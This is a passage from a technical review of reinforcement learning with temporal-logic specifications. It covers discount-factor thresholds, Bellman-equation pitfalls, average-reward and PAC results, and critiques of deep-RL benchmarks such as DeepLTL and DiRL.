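Voloshin and colleagues call this method, which discounts only in accepting states, "eventual discounting." They use a reward of 1 instead of 1 − γ_B, which only multiplies every score by the same number. In the four-state example, runs that miss the goal never visit an accepting state, so the agent chooses correctly with any γ_B. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Alur and colleagues, which assumes a discount factor below 1 at every step.

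For other formulas, ζ has to be large enough. Suppose that the patrolling robot can choose between two parts of a building. In the risky part, every lap carries an unavoidable one-in-a-million chance of hitting an obstacle. The way to the safe part works with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck, but once there it can patrol forever without danger. The satisfaction probability is 0 for the risky part and 0.9 for the safe part. The score of the safe part is always 0.9. The score of the risky part depends on ζ:

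| ζ | Score of the risky part | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | risky |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | risky |
| 0.99999 | 0.909 | risky |
| 0.999999 | 0.500 | safe |
| 0.9999999 | 0.091 | safe |

With a chance of one in a billion per lap, all five values in the table would lead to the wrong choice. Hahn and colleagues prove that some threshold always exists in a finite MDP. It is enough that

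(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ,

where f_max is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final component, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. In the example f_max is about a million and δ is 0.9. Both numbers depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent can't compute the threshold in advance. Alur and colleagues make the same criticism of Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, whose discount factors also have to exceed an unknown threshold.

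If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, however, every ζ between 0 and 1 gives an optimal policy, because only a policy that never gets stuck in a rejecting component can score exactly 1. But the difference between 1 and a score just below it may be too small for the agent to detect. Hahn and colleagues tested this on an MDP of 41 states with two chains. The first chain consists of accepting transitions but ends in a component without any, while the second has no accepting transitions until it reaches an accepting component. If the first chain had 20 accepting transitions and ζ were 0.5, it would score 0.999999. In the experiment, Q-learning with 20,000 episodes assigned the two chains equal values when ζ was small, and the resulting policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As they raised ζ, this probability jumped to 1.

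Hahn and colleagues also ran their method on 21 small models, with up to 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities the method found. This is good evidence that the method works but weak evidence about the choice of ζ, because in 19 of the models the best satisfaction probability is 1, so in theory any ζ would work.

Setting ζ extremely close to 1 also has a drawback. With ζ = 0.999999, the agent reaches the sink after a million accepting transitions on average, so it almost never receives a reward. Bozkurt and colleagues' version gives a reward at every accepting visit, but each reward is then only a millionth of the largest possible total.

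### How far eventual discounting can be wrong

Voloshin and colleagues put a number on the error. If π is the best policy under eventual discounting, and V is the satisfaction probability, then

V* − V(π) ≤ 2 log(1/γ_B) · sup O,

where O is the expected number of accepting visits in the runs of a policy that fail, and sup O is its largest value over all policies. For the risky part of the building O is about a million. With γ_B = 0.99 the bound comes to about 20,000, which says nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1, γ_B would have to be within about 0.00000005 of 1.

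In a finite MDP, sup O is finite. When there are infinitely many policies, as in most continuous environments, it may be infinite, and then the bound guarantees nothing for any γ_B. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers have finite precision and can only represent finitely many policies. That makes sup O finite, but it may still be extremely large. They also claim in their introduction that the optimal policy under eventual discounting maximises the satisfaction probability, which is stronger than what the theorem proves for a fixed γ_B.

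They also argue, more practically, that where the method fails, it picks a policy that is hard to tell from a successful one. This is reasonable, since a robot that completes a million laps before its first collision may be more useful than one that gets stuck at the start one time in ten. Ordinary discounting causes a different kind of mistake, as in the four-state example, where half of the runs fail at the first step.

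Rewards that come only at accepting visits are still rare early in training, so Voloshin and colleagues reuse each recorded step. Because the automaton is fully known, the learning program can work out what would have happened if the automaton had been in a different state. For example, when the patrolling robot moves from the corridor into B in state "A next", the program also stores the same move with state "B next", where it would have earned a reward. The robot can then learn to complete the second half of a lap before it has completed the first half.

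They tested this on a 10 × 10 grid, a small Pacman game, a point moving on a continuous plane and a driving simulator, and report that the trained agent behaved as the formula required in each. Reusing the steps clearly sped up learning everywhere except in the driving simulator. But they compared eventual discounting only with and without the reused steps, so the results show the benefit of the extra data and don't show that eventual discounting beats ordinary discounting on these tasks.

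Shao (2025) argues in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that earlier methods with optimality guarantees are impractical because it is unclear how to choose their key parameters and they need too many samples. Shao develops an algorithm that uses a new product construction, Q-learning and "counterfactual imagining", and tests it on three small environments, including its sensitivity to the parameters. Xuan and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Shao and Kwiatkowska among those that use the two-discount reward and allow γ = 1. A reward of this type still depends on how γ_B compares with the environment's rarest failures.

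All these methods search for a threshold that can't be known. Alur and colleagues prove that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. If a method, like the coin toss, modifies the environment step by step without using its transition probabilities and produces an ordinary discounted reward, it can't guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the formula. This is because small changes in the probabilities change discounted rewards only slightly but can greatly change the probability of satisfying the formula.

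### What goes wrong without any discount

Setting γ = 1 outside accepting states removes the penalty for delay, but it creates a new problem for the learning algorithm. Q-learning and its relatives look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it. For a fixed policy and the two-discount reward, the equation is

V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · E[V(s′)] if s is accepting,

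V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] otherwise,

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. If γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Xuan and colleagues show that with γ = 1 it can have infinitely many.

The example has three states. From the start, action α leads to an accepting state and action β to a non-accepting one, and the agent stays forever in whichever state it enters. For the accepting state, the equation gives a value of 1. For the non-accepting state, it becomes V = V, which any number satisfies. The correct value is 0, but 2 is also a solution, and an agent using that value would choose β and be certain to fail.

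Whether this happens depends on where the estimates start. If the agent evaluates a fixed policy with a table of estimates that all start at 0, the value of the dead end stays at 0. But designers sometimes start with high estimates to encourage exploration, and experience in the dead end would never lower them. In a neural network, training on one state can also change the estimates for others, so the dead end's value could drift away from 0, and updates there would not correct it. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) points out that γ = 1 also undermines the usual argument for convergence, which requires a discount in every update.

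Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique again if the values are set to 0 in every rejecting component (a set of non-accepting states that the policy never leaves). In an unknown environment, the agent has to learn which states these are. A region it has circled a thousand times may be a rejecting component or may have a rare exit to the goal.

Correct values can also lead to a bad policy, because delaying can have the same value as acting now. Hahn and colleagues describe a product with one state and two actions, where one action makes an accepting transition and the other does nothing. Both have value 1, since the agent can always make the accepting transition later. An agent that always breaks the tie by doing nothing never satisfies the formula. Their software avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value.

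### Long-run average rewards

Maximising the long-run average reward per step also removes the penalty for delay, because a finite wait doesn't change that average. In the four-state example, the average reward is 0.5 for a₁ and 1 for a₂, equal to their satisfaction probabilities. Alur and colleagues show that this works for all reachability and safety formulas if the reward can come from a reward machine, an automaton whose state determines the reward for each step.

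With average reward, frequency is again a problem for GF A. A robot that visits A once every million steps satisfies the formula, but its average reward is almost the same as that of a robot that stops visiting A. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels works for this formula in every environment. They leave open whether one could work if it were designed for the environment's states and actions, but not its probabilities.

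Le and colleagues answered yes in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. They first showed why memory is essential, using the example of a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise stay where it is. A car that has made its visit and a car that never makes one both end up staying in the same place forever. Without memory, the reward for staying is the same for both, so their long-run average rewards are also the same.

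Their construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The designer can then find the accepting end components. A reward of 1 for every step inside one isn't enough, because a robot standing still in room A would collect the full reward without ever visiting B. So, for each state in these components, the reward machine specifies one action that keeps the robot on an accepting round, such as "from the corridor, in 'A next', try to enter A". The robot receives 1 for every step while it follows these actions, and 0 from its first deviation onward. A round of ten steps and a round of a thousand steps now have the same average reward of 1.

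If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the reward machine also records every transition seen so far and works out the components from this record. The record may be incomplete at first, so a set of rooms may look closed until the robot first leaves it. But if the robot keeps repeating the same actions, every possible outcome eventually occurs with probability 1, and the machine then corrects its prescription. Keeping this record makes the machine very large, because it needs a separate state for every possible set of transitions. The patrolling robot's product has up to 27 states and 8 actions, which allows 5,832 conceivable transitions.

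The translation preserves near-optimal policies too: a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This doesn't lead to a PAC guarantee, because long-run average rewards have none either. What Le and colleagues obtain is convergence in the limit, with an algorithm that works in rounds. In round k it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

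γ = 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

The failure probabilities add up to less than 1.65, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. In every finite MDP there is a round after which any sufficiently accurate solution of the discounted problem is also optimal for the average. So from some point on, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

The algorithm doesn't need to know the threshold for γ, because it raises γ until γ passes the threshold. But nobody can tell when that has happened. In the four-state example, the solution to the discounted problem is wrong until round 1,001 when ε = 0.001, and for the first million rounds when ε = 0.000001.

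Palasamudram and colleagues object that the analysis gives no insight into when optimal policies appear, because its discount factors are unrelated to the structure of the environment. They also note that Le and colleagues did not implement the method. In practice, people usually just set the parameter to a large default value, as Alur and colleagues report of Hahn and colleagues' coin toss.

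## How well do the algorithms do on continuous-state tasks?

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so a program can't keep a separate estimate for every state. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network, which applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. Researchers who use these networks rarely follow the theory of discount factors closely. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step, by 0.998 in their main robot environment, because they want the robot to finish quickly even if this slightly lowers the satisfaction probability. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) design a reward with two different discount factors but set both to 0.99 when training their agents.

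In these experiments, agents often fail for a more basic reason, which is that they never come across a reward to learn from.

### Finding a reward at all

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, use a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The cart has to stay below 10 m/s at all times and return to the middle stretch of the track again and again. It also has to bring the tip of the pole first to a low position and then to a high one:

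G slow ∧ GF middle ∧ F(low ∧ F high)

Five numbers describe the state, which is few for a robot. But the automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of these transitions earns a reward. PPO and SAC, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, each had five training runs of 100 million steps. SAC learned nothing useful in any run, and PPO failed in one.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin's remedy is to make the reward change smoothly. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes with constant deceleration a, so that it stops after 50/a metres. It has to stop between 10 and 20 metres away, so a must lie between 2.5 and 5 m/s². For most values outside this range, the reward hardly changes with a, so the agent can't learn from it whether to brake harder or more gently. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin replace each yes-or-no label with a probability. The proposition "x > 10" becomes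 true with probability 1/(1 + e^−(x−10)), which is 0.27 at 9 metres and 0.73 at 11. The automaton is then in several states at once, each with some probability, and the reward rises gradually as the car gets closer to the right place.

This method works only with a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in an action would affect all later states. The experiments used the simulator dFlex with SHAC and AHAC, two learning algorithms designed for differentiable simulators. Besides the cart, they included three simulated walking robots: the one-legged Hopper (10 state dimensions), the two-legged Cheetah (17) and the four-legged Ant (37). Each robot has to keep its body above a critical height, repeatedly rise a little higher, speed up, and later stop.

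SHAC and AHAC reached returns above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, within 20 million steps on the cart and the Hopper, and eventually above 0.9 on the Cheetah. PPO needed the full 100 million steps on the Hopper and learned worse policies on the Cheetah and the Ant. SAC got stuck in one run on the Hopper and failed consistently on the Cheetah.

In a further test with ordinary labels, SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, and learned no reasonable policy for the Cheetah or the Ant. In another test with simplified formulas, all four algorithms eventually learned near-optimal policies for every robot, so the difficulty of these tasks came more from the formulas than from the robots' bodies.

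Bozkurt, Belta and Lin treat the returns as proxies for the satisfaction probability, but smooth labels also give credit for near misses, so the returns are not success rates. For example, a run in which a and b are always false fails the formula GF(a ∨ b). If each has a smooth label of 0.01, and the discount factors are 0.99 in accepting states and 0.9999 elsewhere, the run still earns a return of 0.67. A theorem in the paper would limit the error to 0.01 in this case, but its proof assumes that the worst error comes from misreading every proposition at once, and here misreading either one is enough. The comparison between the four algorithms is still fair, because they all learned from the same smooth reward.

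Hindsight experience replay needs no special simulator. When the agent misses its goal, the program stores the attempt a second time as if the goal had been the place the agent reached, so the agent learns how to reach places even while it fails at its task. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines this with reusing each step under other automaton states, as Voloshin and colleagues do. Its formulas describe finite runs, and the propositions can be arithmetic formulas such as (x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03². A general-purpose solver checks whether the propositions are true, so the designer doesn't have to program a labelling function.

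The experiments used a simulated car with six state dimensions and a two-jointed arm with eleven. Each run lasted 200 steps, or 300 for the hardest task, and training was repeated 20 times. In the hardest task, the car must pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given space, facing the right way. DDPG, the underlying learning algorithm, learned this task only when combined with both step reuse and hindsight. Without them, it failed completely on both tasks that involved proper parking. Reusing steps helped most when the automaton was complicated, and hindsight helped most when the goal was hard to find. On the arm, the advantage was smaller, and no method was best throughout.

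*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also relies on hindsight. Removing it lowered the average success rate over four kinds of task from 91.5% to 12.9%.

Another approach is to reward partial progress. For infinite tasks, *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* rewards the agent according to how much of an accepting cycle of the automaton it has completed. A patrolling robot would get some credit for reaching A, before it completes the lap by reaching B. The method is meant for agents that also have an ordinary reward to maximise, with the formula as a constraint.

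### Avoiding obstacles on the way

Manganaris and colleagues trained a point moving on a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged Ant, all in simulation. The agents had to reach one or two goals, in some tasks while avoiding an obstacle region. Each method trained for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds, and they then tested every policy in 16 runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rates in per cent, in the order point, quadcopter, Ant:

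| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁, then g₂ | 84 / 100 / 99 | 99 / 99 / 91 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| g₁ and g₂ in either order | 99 / 93 / 99 | 100 / 93 / 76 | 61 / 0 / 3 |
| g₁, never touching the obstacle | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 9 | 4 / 3 / 4 |
| g₁ without touching the obstacle, then g₂ | 60 / 98 / 88 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| g₁ and g₂ in a loop, never touching the obstacle | 63 / 83 / 78 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

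The logical options method trains a separate policy for each goal, using 5 million steps per policy, and then plans the order of the goals. It matched or beat the new method on several tasks without obstacles. With an obstacle, it almost always failed, even though the agent lost 1,000 points for every unsafe step in training. The reward machine method, which ended the run whenever the agent touched the obstacle and gave extra rewards for progress, rarely learned anything.

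The new method uses one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate the smallest safety margin the agent will have at any later time. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated margin is positive. Methods for safe reinforcement learning usually add up all future violations instead and keep the total below a limit. When Manganaris and colleagues switched to this approach, success on the tasks with obstacles dropped from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four limits they tried.

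Some complete failures are not visible in the averages. For the point in the fourth task, the paper gives a success rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8 over the five seeds. These two numbers are possible only if three policies succeeded in every test and two in none. A designer who trained only once would have had a 40% chance of getting a useless policy.

### Splitting a task into subtasks

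Training one policy for each goal and planning over them is an older idea. One early version used SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). It has four constructions:

- achieve b: reach a state where b is true.
- φ ensuring b: carry out φ while keeping b true.
- φ₁; φ₂: carry out φ₁ and then φ₂.
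- φ₁ or φ₂: carry out either one.

Every SPECTRL task ends after finitely many steps, so the language can't express endless patrolling.

Jothimurugan, Bansal, Bastani and Alur built a system called DiRL on this language in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021). DiRL turns the task into a graph whose vertices are regions of the state space and whose edges are subtasks, such as "get from region A to region C without hitting an obstacle". It learns a separate neural network policy for each edge and estimates how often that policy succeeds. Suppose one route has two edges with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has two edges with rates of 0.95 and 0.6. The first route succeeds with probability 0.72 and the second with probability 0.57, so DiRL picks the first.

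DiRL finds the best route with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using −log of the success rate as each edge's length. It alternates between learning and planning. Once it has found the best route to a region, it trains policies for the edges that leave the region, starting from the states that the earlier policies actually reach. Jothimurugan, Bansal, Bastani and Alur tested DiRL on navigation through rooms and on pick-and-place tasks with a simulated robot arm.

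However, the result may not be optimal, because each policy learns only to complete its own subtask. A robot that can enter region A from either side will learn to enter from the easier side, even if an obstacle then blocks its way to C. Planners that combine ready-made policies have the same weakness, which Jackermeier and Abate call "myopic".

DeepLTL trains a single policy that takes the whole remaining plan as an input. A search program lists the possible routes to an accepting cycle in the formula's automaton. It turns each route into a sequence of steps, where each step specifies what to reach and what to avoid in the meantime. To oscillate between green and blue without touching yellow, the sequence is "reach green, avoid yellow; reach blue, avoid yellow", repeated a few times. The policy network receives this sequence together with the robot's observations, and a second network estimates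 which sequence is most promising from the robot's current position.

In training, the agent practises random short sequences. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. It can then attempt a new formula without further training, as long as the formula uses the same propositions.

The main test environment, ZoneEnv, is a walled plane with eight round zones in four colours, placed at random in each run. The robot controls its acceleration and steering, and it senses the zones with a simulated lidar. In FlatWorld, a point moves in one of eight directions on a square with overlapping regions. After 15 million training steps, Jackermeier and Abate tested each method with five seeds and 500 runs per seed. These are the success rates on formulas that a robot can complete in finite time:

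| Environment | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoneEnv, six formulas | 90–98% | 85–89% | 14–93% |
| FlatWorld, five formulas | 86–100% | 0–82% | 7–100% |

GCRL-LTL learns how to reach each region and plans over these skills, while LTL2Action feeds the formula into the network. GCRL-LTL never succeeded at F(orange ∧ (¬red U magenta)), which DeepLTL always completed. LTL2Action had a success rate of only 14% on a task that required the robot to visit green before blue. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL improves on GCRL-LTL more in speed than in success rate. On the slowest formula, DeepLTL took 303 steps on average, compared with 452 for GCRL-LTL.

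Planning ahead matters most when one of the possible routes is dangerous. Jackermeier and Abate let a robot visit either a green or a yellow zone, but arranged the zones so that a blue one, which it had to avoid, made green the worse choice. GCRL-LTL headed for green and succeeded in 9.2% of the runs, compared with 79.6% for DeepLTL and 50.2% for LTL2Action. They designed this layout to expose the weakness of GCRL-LTL, so the results don't show how often such situations arise.

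### Repeating a task

Papers measure success differently on tasks that never end. Jackermeier and Abate count the rounds the robot completes in a run. For GF blue ∧ GF green in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL completed 4.2 rounds on average and GCRL-LTL completed 3.1. With a third colour to visit and a fourth to avoid, the averages were 1.7 and 1.3. In FlatWorld, DeepLTL completed 12.1 and 7.0 rounds on two such formulas, compared with 7.2 and 4.6 for GCRL-LTL.

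They also tested tasks such as FG blue, where the robot has to enter a blue zone and stay there. They counted how many steps the robot stayed after committing to the zone. DeepLTL averaged 563 steps and GCRL-LTL 266. GCRL-LTL has no explicit way of committing, so they started its count when the robot first entered the zone, which may have put GCRL-LTL at a disadvantage. For both kinds of task, the paper reports averages but not the share of runs that avoided every mistake.

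Manganaris and colleagues report a success rate for their loop task, but they count a run as successful if the agent completes at least one loop in 1,000 steps and never touches the obstacle. The agent earns reward only in accepting states, and its average reward was 2.2 for the point, 2.4 for the quadcopter and 0.9 for the Ant, so most runs can't have contained many loops.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives a simulated four-legged robot a longer list of requirements. The robot has to visit a blue and a purple landmark again and again, and go to a yellow one after every visit to an orange one. It must never enter a red area or collide with a second robot that patrols around it. Runs lasted 675 steps, or 135 seconds.

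Their agent does all this without an automaton. One network, the predictor, takes the history of the run as input and estimates the probability that the current policy will eventually satisfy the formula. A second network, the actor, chooses actions using the robot's observations and the predictor's internal features. To predict well, the predictor has to keep track of how much of the task is done, which is what an automaton records. Brozovich and colleagues checked this with a linear classifier, which identified the correct automaton state from the predictor's features in 99.6% of cases.

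The agent earned an average reward of 0.0905 over five seeds, compared with 0.0724 for cycle experience replay and 0.0566 for Voloshin and colleagues' method, both of which had access to the automaton. The lead over cycle experience replay is smaller than the spread of that method's results (± 0.0216). The agent receives one point for each completed round, so we can use these averages to rank the methods, but they don't measure how often the robot broke a rule. The agent also learned more slowly than the other two methods. If each of the 1,000 training iterations used 512 full runs, it made about 346 million decisions during training.

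The accompanying proof covers less than the experiment because it assumes that a task is complete once the automaton enters an accepting state, which is never true of GF formulas.

### Longer formulas and deadlines

Jackermeier and Abate tested long formulas mostly in LetterWorld, a discrete grid of 49 squares with letters on 24 of them. The agents had trained on sequences of at most three steps and then had to visit twelve letters in a given order. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of runs, GCRL-LTL in 93% and LTL2Action in 89%. When the agents had to visit six letters and avoid a different letter on the way to each, DeepLTL succeeded in 95% of runs, but GCRL-LTL fell to 62% and LTL2Action to 13%.

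The size of the automaton was a poor guide to difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula with a 656-state automaton, but only 82% of the time on a much shorter formula that required the agent to reach f while avoiding five other letters. Each letter appears twice, so ten squares were forbidden and the agent had little room to move.

In the continuous environment ZoneEnv, DeepLTL succeeded in 92% and 94% of runs on two formulas with automata of 15 and 19 states. RAD-embeddings, which compresses the whole automaton into one input for the network, matched DeepLTL on smaller formulas but succeeded in only 65% and 66% of runs on these two. In FlatWorld, which is also continuous, success generally declined for both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL as the number of regions rose from 8 to 20. Jackermeier and Abate suggest that some training runs produce an agent that never learns to reach one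 particular region, and so fails every task that includes it.

Deadlines add a different difficulty, because the agent has to remember when something happened. Signal temporal logic extends LTL with time limits and propositions about real-valued signals. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai tested two formulas of this kind. The shorter one requires a signal x to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. The longer one also requires x to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps after every visit to either target (above 3 or below −3).

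Their reward machine starts a timer whenever the agent visits a target, and it can keep up to 50 timers. The agent can see the timers that are running. For comparison, they trained agents that saw the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal, and agents with a recurrent network that could learn what to remember. They used five simulated environments from the Gymnasium collection, ranging from a cart with a pole to a dexterous robot hand. Training lasted 400,000 steps with five seeds, and each evaluation had 100 runs of up to 500 steps.

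On the shorter formula, agents with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the other agents matched them only in Fetch, a robot arm environment. When the deadline was added, the other agents did much worse, while those with the reward machine remained at or near the optimum. In Fetch, the results of the agents with the reward machine improved, perhaps because the deadline gave them more to learn from.

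These results are less varied than the list of environments suggests, because in every environment the formula refers only to a horizontal position, which the researchers rescaled so that the agent could reach the targets. The agents without a reward machine also learned from a different reward, a score for how far the partial run is from violating the formula. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the timers from that of the reward.

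### Simulators, hand-made help and real robots

All these systems relied on more than a formula. Jackermeier and Abate designed a curriculum for each environment, starting with single targets and moving on to harder sequences once the agent did well. In LetterWorld, training without the curriculum was slower and less reliable. Brozovich and colleagues gave their robot a ready-made walking controller, so the agent only had to choose among a few speeds and turning rates. Manganaris and colleagues assume that the designer can state each goal as a position, since hindsight replay requires a way to tell what would have counted as success. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin's method requires a differentiable simulator and a differentiable function for every proposition.

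Only Manganaris and colleagues used a real robot, a UR5e arm with six joints. It had to move its tip to three positions in a storage cabinet, one after another, without touching the wall or the table:

F(p₁ ∧ XF(p₂ ∧ XF p₃)) ∧ G ¬(wall ∨ table)

The agent learned this in simulation, where it could move the tip in six directions, and it succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs. The researchers then ran the policy on the real arm and describe the deployment as successful, but they give no number of runs or success rate. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the policy chose its actions from the state of the simulation. The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out the learned movements, but it doesn't test whether the policy can cope with faulty sensors or an object in the wrong place. Manganaris and colleagues list such mismatches as an open problem.

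### The studies side by side

The last column of the table marks the formulas that are truly infinite-horizon, meaning that no finite run can confirm them. It does not mark tasks such as "reach g₁, then g₂", which a finite run can confirm.

| Study | Continuous environments (state dimensions) | Training | Main result | Truly infinite-horizon formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiRL (2021) | rooms, simulated robot arm | one policy for each subtask | learned pick-and-place | none |
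| Jackermeier and Abate | ZoneEnv; FlatWorld (2) | 15 million steps | 86–100% success on finite tasks; 1.7 to 12.1 rounds per run on repeated ones | the GF and FG tasks |
| Bozkurt, Belta and Lin | cart (5), Hopper (10), Cheetah (17), Ant (37) | 100 million steps | near-optimal returns | all |
| Manganaris and colleagues | point, quadcopter, Ant; real arm | 5 million steps in the main tests | 60–100% success | the loop, and the tasks that forbid obstacles throughout, including the real arm's |
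| Olivieri and colleagues | car (6), two-jointed arm (11) | 20 training runs per task | only the combined method learned the hardest parking task | none |
| Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai | five Gymnasium environments | 400,000 steps | at or near the optimum with deadlines | both |
| Brozovich and colleagues | four-legged robot | 1,000 iterations | highest average reward of three methods | all the robot's tasks |

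## Do the experiments measure what the theorems rule out?

The benchmark scores of the trained agents differ from a PAC guarantee in several ways:

| | PAC guarantee | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | infinite | fixed, often 1,000 steps |
| Environment | any MDP with the given numbers of states and actions | one that the researchers chose in advance |
| Training | a single training run gives a near-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ | an average over several training runs |
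| Standard of comparison | V*, the best that any policy can achieve | other algorithms |
| Settings of the algorithm | fixed before the agent meets the environment | adjusted to the environment |

The experiments cannot contradict the theorems, if only because no score in a handful of simulators can refute a theorem about all environments. For any one environment, a program that ignores its samples and prints an optimal policy for that environment has a perfect guarantee there.

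Averages can hide training runs that fail completely, as in the tests by Manganaris and colleagues. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) compare six algorithms in four environments under one protocol. They train each algorithm with 10 random seeds, run each policy 512 times on each formula, and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval. In one environment, GCRL-LTL has a success rate of 0.55 ± 0.27. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.38 between the ten policies, so many of them must have had success rates far above or below 0.55.

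Tuning gives the algorithm information that the theorems assume it lacks. Jaxolotl has separate hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for each method and environment. If a researcher tries 20 settings for 15 million steps each, producing the final policy took 300 million samples. The right γ for a reward built from a formula also depends on the transition probabilities, so a researcher who changes γ until the agent succeeds has indirectly learned something about them.

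### Scores for tasks that never end

If a finite run can confirm that a formula is satisfied, researchers report the share of runs that satisfy it. Some runs are still undecided at the cut-off, and *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) counts these separately. One method satisfied a formula in 62% of runs and violated it in 2%, leaving 36% undecided.

For formulas such as GF A, *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) calls it standard to count visits to accepting states, as Jackermeier and Abate do. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) counts completed accepting cycles over 1,000 steps.

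These counts depend on details of the automaton. *PlatoLTL* (2026) explains that in tasks such as FG blue, the agent gets a visit at every step once it has committed to staying in blue, so it collects hundreds. For four other formulas, the agent gets one visit at the first step, whatever it does.

A count can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one patrolling robot completes six laps in every run and then hits an obstacle, while another completes four laps per run and never hits anything. The first robot scores 6 and the second scores 4, but the first satisfies the specification with probability 0 and the second with probability 1.

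### Why a cut-off makes a task learnable

If runs end after H steps, "always up" becomes "up for H steps", which is a finitary formula. Yang and colleagues prove that every finitary formula has a PAC guarantee, which is the "if" half of their theorem. The proof turns the formula into a reward:

1. Translate the formula into a finite automaton that enters an accepting state exactly when the formula has become true. The automaton has no loops except at its final states, so the outcome is settled after at most H steps, where H is the length of its longest path.
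2. Combine the automaton with the environment, and give a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters the accepting state. Each run then earns 1 or 0, so the expected total reward, without discounting, is the satisfaction probability.
3. Since no reward comes after step H, apply a learning algorithm for finite-horizon rewards that already has a PAC guarantee.

For the last step they use ORLC, an algorithm by Dann and colleagues. The number of transitions it needs is at most of the order of

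( |S| |A| H³ / ε² + |S|² |A| H⁴ / ε ) · log(1/δ),

where |S| is the number of states in the product and |A| the number of actions. This leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The expression is polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and it contains no transition probability.

Transition probabilities can drop out because an event that is too rare to show up in enough samples is also too rare to matter within H steps. The mirrored environments, where one action leads to the goal and the other to a trap, each with probability p per step, show how this works. Suppose that the agent has to reach the goal within 1,000 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. There are two cases:

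- If p is below 0.0001, even the best policy reaches the goal in time with probability less than 0.1. Every policy is then within ε of optimal, so a wrong guess does no harm.
- If p is at least 0.0001, an agent that waits for an exit during 16,094 samples, and guesses if it sees none, picks the wrong action with probability at most 0.1.

So 16,094 samples are enough for every p. Without the cut-off, the first case no longer applies, because the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1 however small p is.

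A polynomial bound can still be enormous. For the patrolling robot's product, which has 27 states and 8 actions, the expression comes to about 10¹⁷ transitions when H = 1,000, ε = δ = 0.1 and the learner counts the steps separately. A simulator running a million steps per second would need more than 4,000 years to generate them. The automaton's size can also be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Yang and colleagues' definition of "polynomial" allows this because it treats the formula as fixed.

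The bound is an upper limit, so a particular environment may need far fewer samples, as the mirrored pair does. In a continuous environment, |S| is infinite, so the bound gives no number.

### Is a finite horizon enough?

Jothimurugan and colleagues write that in practice "it is often sufficient to consider finitary specifications", such as reaching one or more targets or staying safe for a limited time. A delivery robot has to arrive within a reasonable time, and even a patrolling robot operates only until it wears out.

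However, the same tutorial gives "repeatedly monitor an area" as an example of a naturally infinite task. Lasting safety is another, since a robot should avoid people for as long as it operates, not just for the first 1,000 steps. The designer could set H to cover the robot's whole working life, but a robot that makes five decisions per second makes about 158 million in a year. Raising H from 1,000 to cover just that year multiplies the H⁴ term in the bound by more than 10²⁰.

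A short horizon takes less computation, but it can change which policy is best. In the four-state MDP with a choice between a 50% gamble and a long wait, suppose that waiting reaches the goal with probability 0.001 per step. Waiting is then better than the gamble only if the run lasts longer than about 700 steps. The right horizon, like the right discount factor, therefore depends on an unknown probability.

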